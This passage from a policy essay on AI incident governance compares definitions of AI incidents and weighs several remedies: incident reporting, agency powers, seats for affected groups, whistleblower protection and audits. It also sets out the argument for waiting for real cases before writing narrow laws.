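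Which harms count as incidents depends on the definition, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near miss that involves AI, while the definition from AIAAIC, another register, requires a sudden event that becomes public. Hiring software that quietly rejected older applicants for years would not qualify under AIAAIC's wording.

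Companies would have to pay for the reporting and might face lawsuits over what they disclosed, so many would report as little as they could. Regulators should also collect the number of people each system affects. Without that number, they can't tell whether a system is becoming more dangerous or only more popular.

An agency with standing powers can act faster than a legislature, as the FCC did with cloned voices. Hung and colleagues cite federal AI measures that took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days, though that one concerned flood forecasting research and was not very urgent. But an agency depends on its budget and leaders. The FEC can't make rules without a quorum, and New York City barely enforced its hiring law.

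Governments could also reserve seats on advisory boards or regulators for affected groups, such as tenants or benefit claimants. Saeri and colleagues' panel judged that users and the public were the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and that developers and governments were the most responsible for preventing them. Seats are easy to create, but companies can outvote or ignore the people who fill them, and one tenant can't speak for all tenants. Bereaved parents changed chatbot law without seats because they had transcripts and lawyers. A rejected applicant usually has neither, and a right to learn the reason for the rejection would probably help her more than a seat would.

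Brookings also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, since employees are often the first to notice that a system is harming people. This may be the most cost-effective of these remedies, because it costs companies little unless they are hiding something. But employees can report only what they notice, and a biased score may look normal to the people who work with it.

### The case for waiting

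Critics of general duties can argue that legislators write better laws after they have seen a harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's sponsors had Elliston Berry's months of unanswered requests in mind when they gave platforms 48 hours to remove an image. State laws on intimate images, written after years of real cases, have survived in court. Legislatures passed the first election deepfake laws before the harm arrived, and several laws of this kind have since failed in court. Congress has not passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act in seven years.

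The argument is good for harms that people can see, but narrow bills stall too, as the DEFIANCE Act has. Narrow laws also miss close variants, such as the bikini pictures Grok generated.

But the argument for waiting fails when victims don't know what happened to them, because legislators may never learn of their cases. Legislators could therefore require information now and wait for real cases before they punish conduct. Requiring audits, incident reports and explanations for rejected applicants would forbid very little, and it would reveal the cases that legislators need to write a good narrow law. Businesses will still object to the cost. Information is also useless unless someone acts on it, and New York City's audit law doesn't require employers to act on what their audits find.
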